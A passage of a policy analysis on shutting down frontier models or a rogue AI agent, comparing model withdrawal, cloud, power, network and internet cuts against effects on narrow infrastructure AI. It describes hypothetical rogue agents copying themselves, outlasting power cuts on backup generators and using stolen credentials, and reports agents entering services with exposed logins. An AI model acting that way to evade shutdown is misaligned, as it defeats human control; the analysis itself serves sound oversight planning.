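Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans because it lacked the information. An order that exempted critical infrastructure could fail for the same reason, since a provider may not know that one of its accounts belongs to a grid operator. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June avoided the nationality problem by listing approved organisations in an annex and covering their foreign employees too, so Anthropic only had to check which organisation a customer belonged to. Anthropic described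 the approved group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". But the letter came two weeks after the shutdown, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

An order that names one model is also a poor way to remove an ability that other models share. Anthropic tested several older and less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government took the danger more seriously. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the order disrupted a great many users while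 the ability that worried the government was still available in other models.

The eventual remedy was narrower than the shutdown. Anthropic trained a classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that Amazon had reported. It blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. A provider with such a classifier ready could stop one kind of use without interrupting D's outage reviews. The classifier is also a narrow model, so an order to stop all AI would switch it off too.

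None of this shows how a withdrawal would work against a system that resisted it. The government feared what people might do with the models, and the models did nothing to keep themselves running. Anthropic complied despite disagreeing. Its customers had only remote access, so the company had to close off that access, which is much easier than finding every running copy. Even OpenAI needed nine days in July to finish shutting down its own research models.

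### Shared hosting in the cloud

Cloud companies rent out computing power from data centres, which they group into regions. They can withdraw one model without affecting other customers' software, as Amazon did at Anthropic's request. Closing a whole region would affect many more customers, because one physical server can run software for several of them at once, and thousands may rely on the same storage and login services. The forecaster in case B might share a building with a rogue agent, a bank's website and a hospital's appointment system. The cloud company can see that a customer has rented a machine, but may not know that a grid operator needs the machine's output.

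Accidental outages are the best evidence of what shutting down a cloud region would do. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region left software unable to find the network address of a widely used database service. Amazon fixed the original fault in about three hours, but its services took about 15 hours to return to normal. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and, in Britain, Lloyds Bank. The servers had power throughout, so a deliberate shutdown of the region would probably cause wider disruption and a slower recovery.

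Amazon's Ring doorbells also had problems that day, even though the devices were in people's homes and had electricity. An embedded system keeps working through a cloud shutdown only if the computing it needs happens on site. The pump monitor in case A would keep working because it runs on the plant's own controller, but it would stop if the same model ran in the cloud.

A regional shutdown could harm a narrow model more than a frontier one. Large AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. A provider that serves its frontier model from several regions can redirect customers when one closes, so the outage software in case D might lose service for only a few minutes. A small vendor might run its demand forecaster in a single region and have nowhere to redirect its customers. Closing a region therefore makes sense against an agent that is running only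 there, but it is a bad way to withdraw a popular hosted model.

The vendor could move the forecaster if it had a copy elsewhere. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, which could leave displaced customers without replacement capacity. The forecaster doesn't need AI chips, so it would be easier to move than a frontier model. The same paper warns that disruption at AI data centres can spread to connected infrastructure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes how utilities and other operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they learn to guard against its failures, and this trend is increasing the risk that disruption will spread.

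### Chips and power in a data centre

The company that operates a data centre can be more selective than someone who cuts off the building. It can disconnect a single chip, a rack of servers or a whole hall. If it knows which machines the agent in case E is using, it can switch those off and leave the rest running.

An operator that doesn't know exactly where the agent is could still start by shutting down the specialised AI chips. The demand forecaster would probably stay on, but a large weather model would go off because it needs the same kind of hardware as a chatbot. Any hosted frontier model in the building would also go off, including one that D relied on. This is a useful compromise if the operator is confident that the agent needs AI chips, but the operator would still have to inspect the ordinary servers.

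Cutting the electricity supply from outside is much less selective. The October 2026 white paper by Colgan and colleagues at Brown University ranks six responses to an out-of-control AI and puts disconnection from the grid last, as the least precise and most costly. The first five are monitoring, voluntarily revoking credentials or network access, shutting down the model, closing the facility, and forcing network companies to disconnect it.

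In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues consider when anyone would need to resort to cutting the power. Officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside in a catastrophe that threatened civilisation, but the paper focuses more on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that the authorities can identify. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space for their own servers. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The original developer can't switch the agent off because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version.

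A power cut in that example would also affect the other companies in the building. If the utility in case C rented space there for its servers, its alarm summaries would stop along with the rogue agent. A language model on the utility's own premises would keep running.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for something inside a building that harms people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route if private companies refuse to act, but the AI agent might copy itself elsewhere before the court ruled.

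The white paper identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

Backup power is a serious obstacle because engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails. The white paper refers to two recent events in which data centres did so after losing their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has an unusually large concentration of data centres, has had several such episodes:

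- In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line lasted less than a tenth of a second. Protective equipment at dozens of data centres treated the dip in voltage as an outage and switched them to backup power. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, according to NLR, a US energy laboratory.
- In February 2025, about 40 data centres switched to backup power together after another line malfunctioned. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, according to the economics blog MishTalk.
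- In the summer of 2025, a fire at a substation in Loudoun County left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*.

If officials cut grid power to the data centre in cases B and E, both the forecaster and the agent might therefore keep running for days, until the generators ran out of fuel. To stop the agent sooner, someone would have to turn off the generators, which normally means getting the operator's cooperation or entering the site. An operator willing to do that could instead turn off only the agent's servers and spare the forecaster.

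Cutting the power could also harm people unconnected to the data centre. When demand disappeared in July 2024, the voltage nearby rose to 7% above its normal level, and grid operators had to stabilise it manually. Quartz (2026) describes them scrambling to prevent widespread blackouts. Disconnecting a single data centre with some warning would be much easier to manage. But if officials cut off dozens of suspected sites at once, they could cause a blackout that stopped water pumps and the systems that monitor them.

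US officials have some experience taking data centres off the grid. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that the Department of Energy told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave in July 2026 so that homes could run air conditioning. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that an emergency order in October let an electricity distributor move large customers to backup power if necessary. These measures show that officials can free electricity for other users in an emergency by reducing data centres' demand on the grid, but they don't stop the AI inside, because the data centres switch to their own power supplies.

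### Cutting the network

Disconnecting a data centre from the internet would leave the agent in case E running but stop it from reaching other companies' systems. The forecaster in case B would also keep running, but it couldn't receive weather data or deliver its forecasts, so the grid operator would lose the forecasts as it would in a power cut. Recovery would be easier than after a power cut, because the forecaster could resume work as soon as the connection returned.

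The outage software in case D would lose its hosted model if either end of the connection went down. Its grid simulator might still work on the operator's own computers, and the engineer could review outages without the model's recommendations. The systems in cases A and C need no outside connection, so they would keep running.

A network cut can be very precise if investigators know which addresses the agent uses. Isolating an entire site is harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that this means reaching every company that provides a path to the building, possibly including several carriers and an internet exchange, where networks connect to one another. One missed connection could keep the site online. They say the legal powers to compel these companies are poorly suited to the purpose, untested, or both. A willing operator who controls the building's own network equipment could isolate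 the site much faster.

Shutting down the global internet would treat all connected systems alike. Vermeer finds that it might slow a rogue AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but would severely disrupt essential services. The shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the internet has many alternative routes across many countries. The systems in Cases B and D would fail in practice, along with most hospitals' and banks' online services. The pump monitor would keep running only because it was never connected, whether or not anyone had judged it harmless.

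An electromagnetic pulse, another of the extreme options in Vermeer's RAND paper, would remove even that distinction. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can produce a pulse that damages power grids and electronics over a vast area. It could destroy the pump controller in case A as well as the data centre in case E, along with the equipment people would need to run the pump by hand. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so officials would cause enormous damage and might still not stop it.

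### What each method would leave running

The table assumes that the agent in case E runs in the same data centre as the forecaster in case B, and that the utility in case C keeps its servers on its own premises. The speeds are rough, because most of these methods have never been used against a rogue AI.

| Method | Who can act | How fast | Cases that keep working | Effect on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
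| Suspend one account or agent | The model's provider, or whoever runs the agent | Minutes, once someone has identified it | A, B, C and D | Stops if it has no other access |
| Withdraw one named model | The developer and its cloud partners | Hours for a hosted product; longer to find every internal copy | A, B and C; D if it uses another model | Stops if the developer controls every copy |
| Close a cloud region | The cloud company | Possibly hours; recovery may take longer | A and C; D if its provider can use another region | Stops if it runs only there |
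| Switch off particular chips or racks | The data centre's operator | Minutes to hours if the operator is willing | A and C; B if it uses other machines; D if its model runs elsewhere | Stops if the operator finds all its machines |
| Cut grid power to a data centre | The utility, grid operator or government | No quick legal route in the US; backup power may last days | A and C; B until backup power runs out; D if its model runs elsewhere | Continues until backup power runs out |
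| Disconnect a data centre from the network | The operator, or every company that connects it | Quick with the operator's help; otherwise uncertain | A and C; D if its model runs elsewhere | Keeps running but loses outside contact |
| Shut down the global internet | Governments and network companies worldwide | Untested | A and C | Copies keep running but struggle to spread or coordinate |
| Use an electromagnetic pulse | A military with nuclear weapons | Damage is immediate | None reliably | May stop in the affected area |

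The pump monitor would keep running under every method except the pulse, if the power cut stays confined to the data centre. The forecaster is just as narrow but more exposed, because it runs in someone else's building. Under any method blunter than withdrawing a model, a narrow system's survival depends more on where it runs than on how the law classifies it.

### When would officials need a blunter method?

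The first two methods in the table work only if a provider or developer can stop the dangerous system. The developer of an open-weight model can prevent new downloads but can't stop the copies people already have.

If the agent in case E were running on the same open-weight model that summarises alarms in case C, an order to stop using that model would have to go to everyone who had downloaded it. The utility would probably obey within the hour and lose its summaries, while the people responsible for the rogue agent might ignore the order or not know that they were hosting it. Officials would do better to look for the agent itself, starting with the cloud companies and data centres whose machines it might be using, and leave the utility's copy alone unless the model's weights were the danger.

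A hosted model raises the same problem if someone steals its weights or if it copies itself to machines outside the developer's control. Withdrawing the official version would still help by denying the agent one source of computing power, but it wouldn't reach the copies. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge would require a combination of broader measures and more coordination, and they accept that more disruptive action may be justified.

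How drastically officials must act depends on whether they can find the system's copies and act faster than it spreads. If investigators trace an agent to three data centres with cooperative operators, switching off its machines should be enough. If they know the buildings but not the machines, they may have to stop everything inside, including the forecaster, until they can inspect it. If an operator refuses to help, they may have to seek a court order or force the network companies to disconnect the site.

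Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a rogue agent can re-establish itself elsewhere before the authorities detect it and issue an order. Officials might then consider cutting off more sites at the same time, but each additional site would bring down more unrelated software. They would need good reason to believe that the wider cut would reach the remaining copies, because otherwise they could lose thousands of narrow systems and still have a rogue agent running somewhere else.

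## Are frontier models becoming part of infrastructure themselves?

In Case D, a grid operator relies on recommendations from a hosted frontier model, so a halt on frontier models could affect the power grid. The case is invented, but California's grid operator now uses AI agents for the same job, and the US military used Claude to analyse intelligence until the autumn of 2026. A halt would barely affect power grids or water plants if frontier models were used only in offices and data centres. Otherwise, the disruption would depend on how common these deployments are, which models they use and how much authority those models have.

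### Where each kind of model usually sits

In the Purdue Model, a pressure reading from a water pump can travel from the machinery to the office. A sensor at level 0 produces the reading. At level 1, a programmable controller compares it with a set limit and starts or stops the pump. At level 2, supervisory software known as SCADA displays it on an operator's screen. At level 3, a database called a historian stores it with readings from the rest of the site. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks, where an analyst might use a year of readings to plan maintenance.

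CISA's December 2025 guidance puts predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Its examples include potential uses as well as established ones, so they don't show how many plants follow this pattern.

That arrangement would make a selective halt fairly easy. CISA recommends that plants push data out to an AI system and not give it a standing connection to the control network. At a plant that follows this advice, a language model at level 4 works on copies of the pump's data and cannot reach the controller. The pump would therefore keep running if the provider shut the model down, though the analyst would lose a tool.

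However, the levels are only a rough guide. AI that advises operators can already run at level 3, and CISA does not limit that role to predictive models. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a controller at level 1 could depend on a model in its vendor's cloud. CISA also expects vendors to sell more "intelligent devices" that use AI to engineer and modify control.

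### Preparing to lose a model

CISA advises operators to plan for AI failures, and the same plans would help in a shutdown. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators should decide how badly the AI must perform before the plant switches back to a non-AI system. Their safety and incident-response plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and operators should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.

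Operators should also ask their vendors where the models in a product run, whether the product works without constant internet access, and how to disable its AI features. A water company with those answers would know before any emergency whether an order against a particular provider would affect its equipment.

CISA is stricter about language models. It warns that they can produce plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop.

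A utility that followed all this guidance could probably lose access to a frontier model without putting anyone in danger, but the guidance is voluntary. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that there is no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector. It adds that small utilities mostly buy their technology from others and often can't persuade a supplier to change it. Those utilities may struggle to get suppliers to provide a way to disable the AI, or even to say clearly where it runs.

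A halt would also be harder to handle than an ordinary failure, because every utility that used the same model would need its fallback on the same day, and a vendor's support staff could not help them all at once. Where the fallback is a person, that person needs to have kept up their manual skills, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose them.

### California's outage review

Power companies regularly take lines and generators out of service for repairs. Before they do, someone must check that the outages planned for the same day won't overload the rest of the grid. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) coordinates this for much of the western United States.

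Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time, and analysts spend around 40 hours reviewing requests for each day of outages. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, the software company that worked with CAISO to build Genie, a new AI review system.

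CAISO's pilot of Genie was the first time a US grid operator had used AI to streamline its processes, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). OATI trained Genie's underlying models on CAISO's past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, Latitude Media reported. In July 2025, CAISO's staff were testing the four agents one at a time because "AI systems can hallucinate", as OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur explained. Khuhro reports that Genie is now in production.

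Every night, Genie analyses more than 500 outage requests for the following day in under eight minutes. It checks how each outage would affect the market, compares it with past outages and flags anomalies. An agent then puts the results in a report for the reviewers. Another agent answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises an alert if conditions change. Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

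Almost all of these details come from OATI, which sells the system. The programme for DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026) shows that CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan has also presented the project, but in an OATI-sponsored session with two OATI executives. Khuhro gives figures for Genie's speed but not for how many conflicts it misses or how many of the 40 hours it saves.

Khuhro does not name the model Genie uses, but writes that Genie runs only in OATI's own data centres. That suggests an open-weight model or one OATI trained itself, because developers normally serve closed frontier models from their own servers or through a large cloud company. If so, Genie does the same job as case D but runs more like case C.

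An order telling OpenAI or Anthropic to stop serving a model would then leave Genie running. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover OATI either unless, among other things, the company earned at least $500 million a year from the technology. An order against an open-weight model could apply to Genie, but officials would first have to find out that OATI was using it.

If Genie did stop, CAISO would still have its reviewers and conventional grid software, as it did before 2025. Forty hours is a full working day for five people, so the fallback would be laborious but feasible. It would become less feasible if CAISO cut analysts because Genie had made them faster.

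### Other assistants in the power sector

Case C, in which a language model on a utility's own servers summarises alarms, also has a real counterpart. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents SEA-IT, an alarm assistant from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that runs on an on-premises AI model and is funded by the US Department of Energy. Choi describes AI's role in a control room as guiding operators in real time, automating repetitive tasks and putting raw data in context. But Choi names neither the model nor any utility that uses SEA-IT, so the tool is stronger evidence that control rooms could install such a system than that any have done so.

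Security rules are one reason to keep such a model on site. Choi lists them among the hurdles to using AI in grid operations and summarises their effect as "No cloud". Khuhro reports that EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, is exploring tools that can run open-weight models on a utility's premises when no outside connection is acceptable. Security rules therefore push utilities towards models that no outside provider can switch off.

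That could change. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has pointed to ways of building cloud-based control-room software that complies with the rules. If utilities adopt such software, control rooms could come to depend on hosted models, and a shutdown order to a provider would then affect them immediately.

DISTRIBUTECH's *How Generative AI Can Enhance Utility Network Operations Centers* (2026) describes Southern California Edison's "vision" for a language model that would help the staff who look after the utility's telecoms equipment. Staff would ask questions in ordinary language, and the software would retrieve relevant information for the model to use in its answer. The description does not make clear whether the system is in daily use.

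Dairyland Power Cooperative has built its own generative AI platform, VoltWrite, and offers it as a service to other rural electric cooperatives. Stewart and colleagues give the example of field inspectors who use it through augmented-reality glasses. A small cooperative that subscribes to VoltWrite depends on another utility for the service. In an emergency shutdown, officials who contacted only the big AI companies would miss Dairyland.

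The table compares the four systems. The fallbacks are inferences from what each system does.

| System | Model underneath | Where it runs | Authority | Likely fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie at CAISO | Not named; trained on CAISO's data | OATI's own data centres | Advises; reviewers decide | Analysts with conventional grid software |
| SEA-IT | Not named | On the premises | Helps operators interpret alarms | Operators read the alarms themselves |
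| Southern California Edison's network assistant | A large language model, not named | Not stated | Answers staff's questions | Staff search the records themselves |
| VoltWrite | A private generative model | In-house at Dairyland, which serves other cooperatives | Supports field inspectors and other staff | Inspectors use their usual procedures |

All four give people information, and none is known to send commands to equipment. EPRI's Vikas Singhvi divides a grid operator's work into making sense of a situation, deciding what to do and taking action. The four systems help mainly with the first, although Genie's recommendations also contribute to decisions.

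PNNL is designing agents that would make more of the decisions. In Khuhro's description, an agent would look for overloaded lines or voltage problems, find other paths for the power and check the generators' limits. It would then test its own recommendation by simulating what would happen if part of the grid failed. Conventional power-flow software would run the simulation, so engineers could still use it if the language model were shut down, but they would have to work out for themselves which options to test.

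### Using frontier models to build narrow ones

A utility can also depend on a frontier model that has never run in its plant. Khuhro reports that CAISO distinguishes AI that "helps you build" from AI that "drives the workflow". In a shutdown, these two kinds of dependence would cause trouble at different times.

Suppose the vendor in case B used a hosted frontier model to write the software that prepares weather data and trains the demand forecaster. The finished forecaster never calls the frontier model, so tomorrow's forecast would still arrive on time if the authorities halted every frontier model tonight.

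The vendor would notice the loss when the forecaster next needed work. CISA warns of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data. Stewart and colleagues point to a likely cause: a data centre's electricity use depends on its computing work, not on the weather or the time of day. If several large data centres joined the grid, a forecaster trained on older records could start making serious errors. The vendor's programmers would have to adapt and retrain it without their usual assistant. They would also have to fix any newly found security flaw in the software by hand, and more urgently.

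This kind of dependence is no reason to stop the forecaster, and it is a weak reason to exempt the frontier model from a halt of a few days. The reason for an exemption is stronger if the halt lasts months, especially if the vendor no longer employs anyone who can maintain the code unaided. A local model could reduce the disruption, because a coding assistant on a laboratory's own computers would keep working if hosted models were shut off. Choi's presentation lists "Coding by Your Local AI" as a software breakthrough.

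Building and running can't be separated when AI rewrites a plant's control logic while the plant is operating. CISA advises operators who allow this to add safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person must step in. A halt would leave the logic as it was after the last update, which might be fine for months or wrong as soon as conditions changed. CISA also recommends keeping a record of a known good state, which operators could restore.

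Checking the code is harder if the model that wrote it is the one the authorities consider dangerous. Operators can usually check a controller by comparing its software with a trusted copy, but the suspect model may have written that copy too. They would need engineers or a different tool to review the code, or a version from before the model was involved. A specific suspicion about the code could justify taking a pump monitor out of service for that review.

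### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US military's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how long it takes to replace a frontier model that people rely on. Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024 and won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Until early 2026, Claude was the only language model publicly known to be running on those networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

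Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted the contract to restrict its use for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. In late February 2026, President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. By then Claude was widely embedded in military and national security platforms, according to Fortune (2026).

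Claude's authority was limited. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarised large amounts of information and was not connected to weapons. Like Genie, it provided advice, and people made the decisions.

Predictions of how long it would take to remove Claude varied widely. A source close to Palantir, the defence company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some users warned that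 full replacement could take much longer, according to the headline of Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

Moving the Pentagon's classified AI work off Anthropic's models took a little over seven months. On 10 September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models, including all the work on Maven, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. Later in September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

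The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which also cites the BBC, reports that the Pentagon had originally aimed to stop using them by the end of August. The Pentagon missed that target because Claude was built into several systems.

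Most of the delay came from the systems and procedures around the model. Staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Users also had to learn the new models' weaknesses. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes and miss the different ones its replacement made.

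Contractors were also affected. An investor told CNBC that ten defence companies in one portfolio had backed away from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

Replacing Claude took the military seven months, and it could keep using the model while it prepared the alternatives. An emergency halt would remove the model before the alternatives were ready. The June order against two other Anthropic models, for example, cut off customers within hours. An organisation as dependent on a model as the Pentagon was on Claude could then spend months using a makeshift substitute or doing the work by hand.

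The Pentagon could also choose other frontier models, and it turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and wanted the department to have several. Having several models is good protection against losing one supplier, but it would not help if an order halted all frontier models. The department would then have to fall back on something else, such as ordinary software or more analysts.

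Palantir's role shows that a closed model can also run outside its developer's usual servers. If officials had needed to stop Claude urgently on the classified networks, they might have needed help from Palantir or the Pentagon as well as an order to Anthropic.

A utility could probably replace a model faster than the Pentagon did, because it would have fewer systems to change and no classified networks. But it would have fewer programmers and less influence over its suppliers. A small cooperative that bought its AI inside another product would have to wait for the vendor to replace the model.

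### How much do they overlap now?

There is a good case that frontier models still play only a small part in infrastructure. Much of the power sector's AI does jobs that suit narrow models, such as prioritising maintenance and forecasting demand (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). The utilities NextEra and Santee Cooper have reported savings of $20 million from optimising which power plants run, and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasting (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). Neither optimising plant use nor forecasting requires a model that can write code or hold a conversation.

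Companies that use AI for broader work have mostly started with tasks that don't involve controlling the grid. DISTRIBUTECH's description of the CAISO project notes that market-ready uses had been limited to "low-hanging fruit", such as customer-service chatbots and forecasts from isolated datasets. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power sources. If that AI stopped, some projects would fall behind schedule, but the electricity supply would continue.

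Utilities also have reasons to adopt AI slowly. Choi points out that the grid follows physical laws while AI produces probable answers, and that AI may never have been trained on the extreme events that matter most. Confidentiality agreements keep much of the grid's data out of training. Wilden reports that inconsistent or unauditable results are holding back wider use, and quotes an expert who says few utilities could trace the information behind an AI system's actions or explain those actions afterwards.

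Even the Pentagon had not connected AI to all its systems. In September, an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, did not let staff build agents or use AI inside their email. Work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home could take four hours on government systems.

But adoption can be fast once it starts. Genie went from a pilot to nightly use within about a year, and Claude became widely embedded in the military within about eight months of Anthropic's defence contract. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is now funding AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Khuhro expects more projects to move from pilots to production over the next year, and teams of agents to replace more single models. This is partly a sales forecast, since OATI sells such agents, but the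 government's spending is consistent with it.

New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and found a risk in their "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The auditing problem that Wilden describes may slow adoption, but it would make a halt harder for utilities that already use AI, because a utility that can't reconstruct what its AI did will also struggle to identify which of its operations depend on the model.

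These examples come almost entirely from American electricity companies and the military, so officials can learn little from them about water plants, railways or hospitals. They also don't show what share of utilities use general-purpose models. If hosted frontier models were halted in December 2026, operators of the power systems described here would probably lose time and advice but keep control of their equipment. Some of the assistants might keep working, because they run on a vendor's or utility's own computers.

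A halt would have more serious consequences if these systems acted without a person's approval. When the California pilot began, Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power* reported that Genie could eventually trigger decisions to reroute power in real time. If Genie were halted today, an analyst could take over its work the next morning, but if it were rerouting power, the grid would need a fallback that took over within seconds.

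## How could a shutdown order cover mixed systems without stopping too much or too little?

The outage review in case D is a mixed system because it combines a hosted frontier model with ordinary software and an engineer's judgement. Officials may want to stop the model without losing the rest. An order could name particular models, cover a class of models, stop everything except listed exemptions, or cut connections and permissions while leaving the models in place.

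### Naming particular models

In June, a US Commerce Department letter imposed a licence requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", according to an essay on the blog of the Harvard Law Review. Officials can quickly write an order that names specific models, and such an order doesn't affect systems such as pump monitors and demand forecasters.

Its main weakness is that the people using a model may not know they are using it. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies check model names, aliases, routing logic and fallback behaviour for anything that still pointed to the two models. An alias is an alternative name that software uses to call a model, and routing logic selects which model handles a request. The outage software in case D might request "the latest model" from its vendor and reach a banned one.

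The Pentagon had this problem when it banned a whole company's products. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that even taking an inventory can be complicated, because software companies often subcontract to one another and a user may not realise that an application relies on Anthropic.

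An emergency order can avoid most of this searching by putting the duty on the provider, which can refuse every request to the model, whatever name the request uses. The order should also cover saved versions and models derived from the target, since OpenAI overlooked one saved version in July. The order will still fail to remove the danger if officials name the wrong model or if other models have the same fault.

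### Covering a class of models

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to be able to "pull the plug" on several companies at once. Its paper *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a hypothetical regulator who receives evidence of an imminent emergency but has no infrastructure for responding. An order to stop every model above a compute threshold would suit an emergency in which nobody knew whose model was out of control. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose model was involved when it announced the July break-in.

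Such an order would also stop models that nobody suspected. The think tank CEPA observes that the June order was meant to stop cyberattacks but hurt cyber defenders. Those defenders could still turn to other frontier models, but under a class-wide order they would lose those too, as would the grid operator in case D. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that computing power and company revenue are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is.

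Supporters could reply that a class-wide order would need to last only a few days. The regulator could release each model as investigators cleared it, and could publish a list of covered models in advance so that providers knew whether theirs were included. That would shorten the disruption, but the grid operator would still need a way to keep operating during those days.

### Stopping everything except a list

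An order could instead stop all AI except for listed uses. Nobody appears to propose this for a whole society, though Barnett's suggestion that chips might run only approved models has the same structure. Such an order would cover dangerous systems that officials had overlooked, but it would also stop every harmless system they had failed to list.

Harmless systems would be easy to miss. The owner of the pump monitor in case A may not think of it as AI. Monique Bhargava, a partner at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that larger companies don't always know when AI functions in their vendors' products are turned on.

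Officials could reduce these omissions by listing types of model rather than individual installations. For example, the list could cover any model that returns only numbers or labels and cannot run code or change its own software. A plant manager could check a pump monitor against that description without seeking approval. Listing a sector, such as electricity or water, is riskier because a utility may use frontier models as well as narrow ones.

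### Cutting connections and permissions

The remaining approach is to restrict what a system can access. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks an agent's credentials. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account.

This suits mixed systems well. In case D, the grid operator could block the agents' access to its maintenance records and simulator but let the engineer keep asking the model questions by hand. The language model in case C already has few permissions that could be removed.

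An operator can revoke only the credentials it controls. In July, OpenAI's agents used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. MuleSoft promises that its order will hold "even if the agent tries to evade it", but an operator can't cancel a password that an agent has stolen from someone else. A capable model that keeps running might also find another way into a service.

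An order can combine these approaches. It could require the developer to stop all inference by the agent in case E, and require other users of the same model to remove its permissions while investigators examine the model. If they find the model itself is dangerous, the order could stop it everywhere.

### The exemption problem

Exempting critical infrastructure is the obvious way to keep an order from interrupting electricity or water. The Commerce Department did something similar two weeks into the June shutdown, when it let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The first customers to regain access therefore received the version with fewer safeguards.

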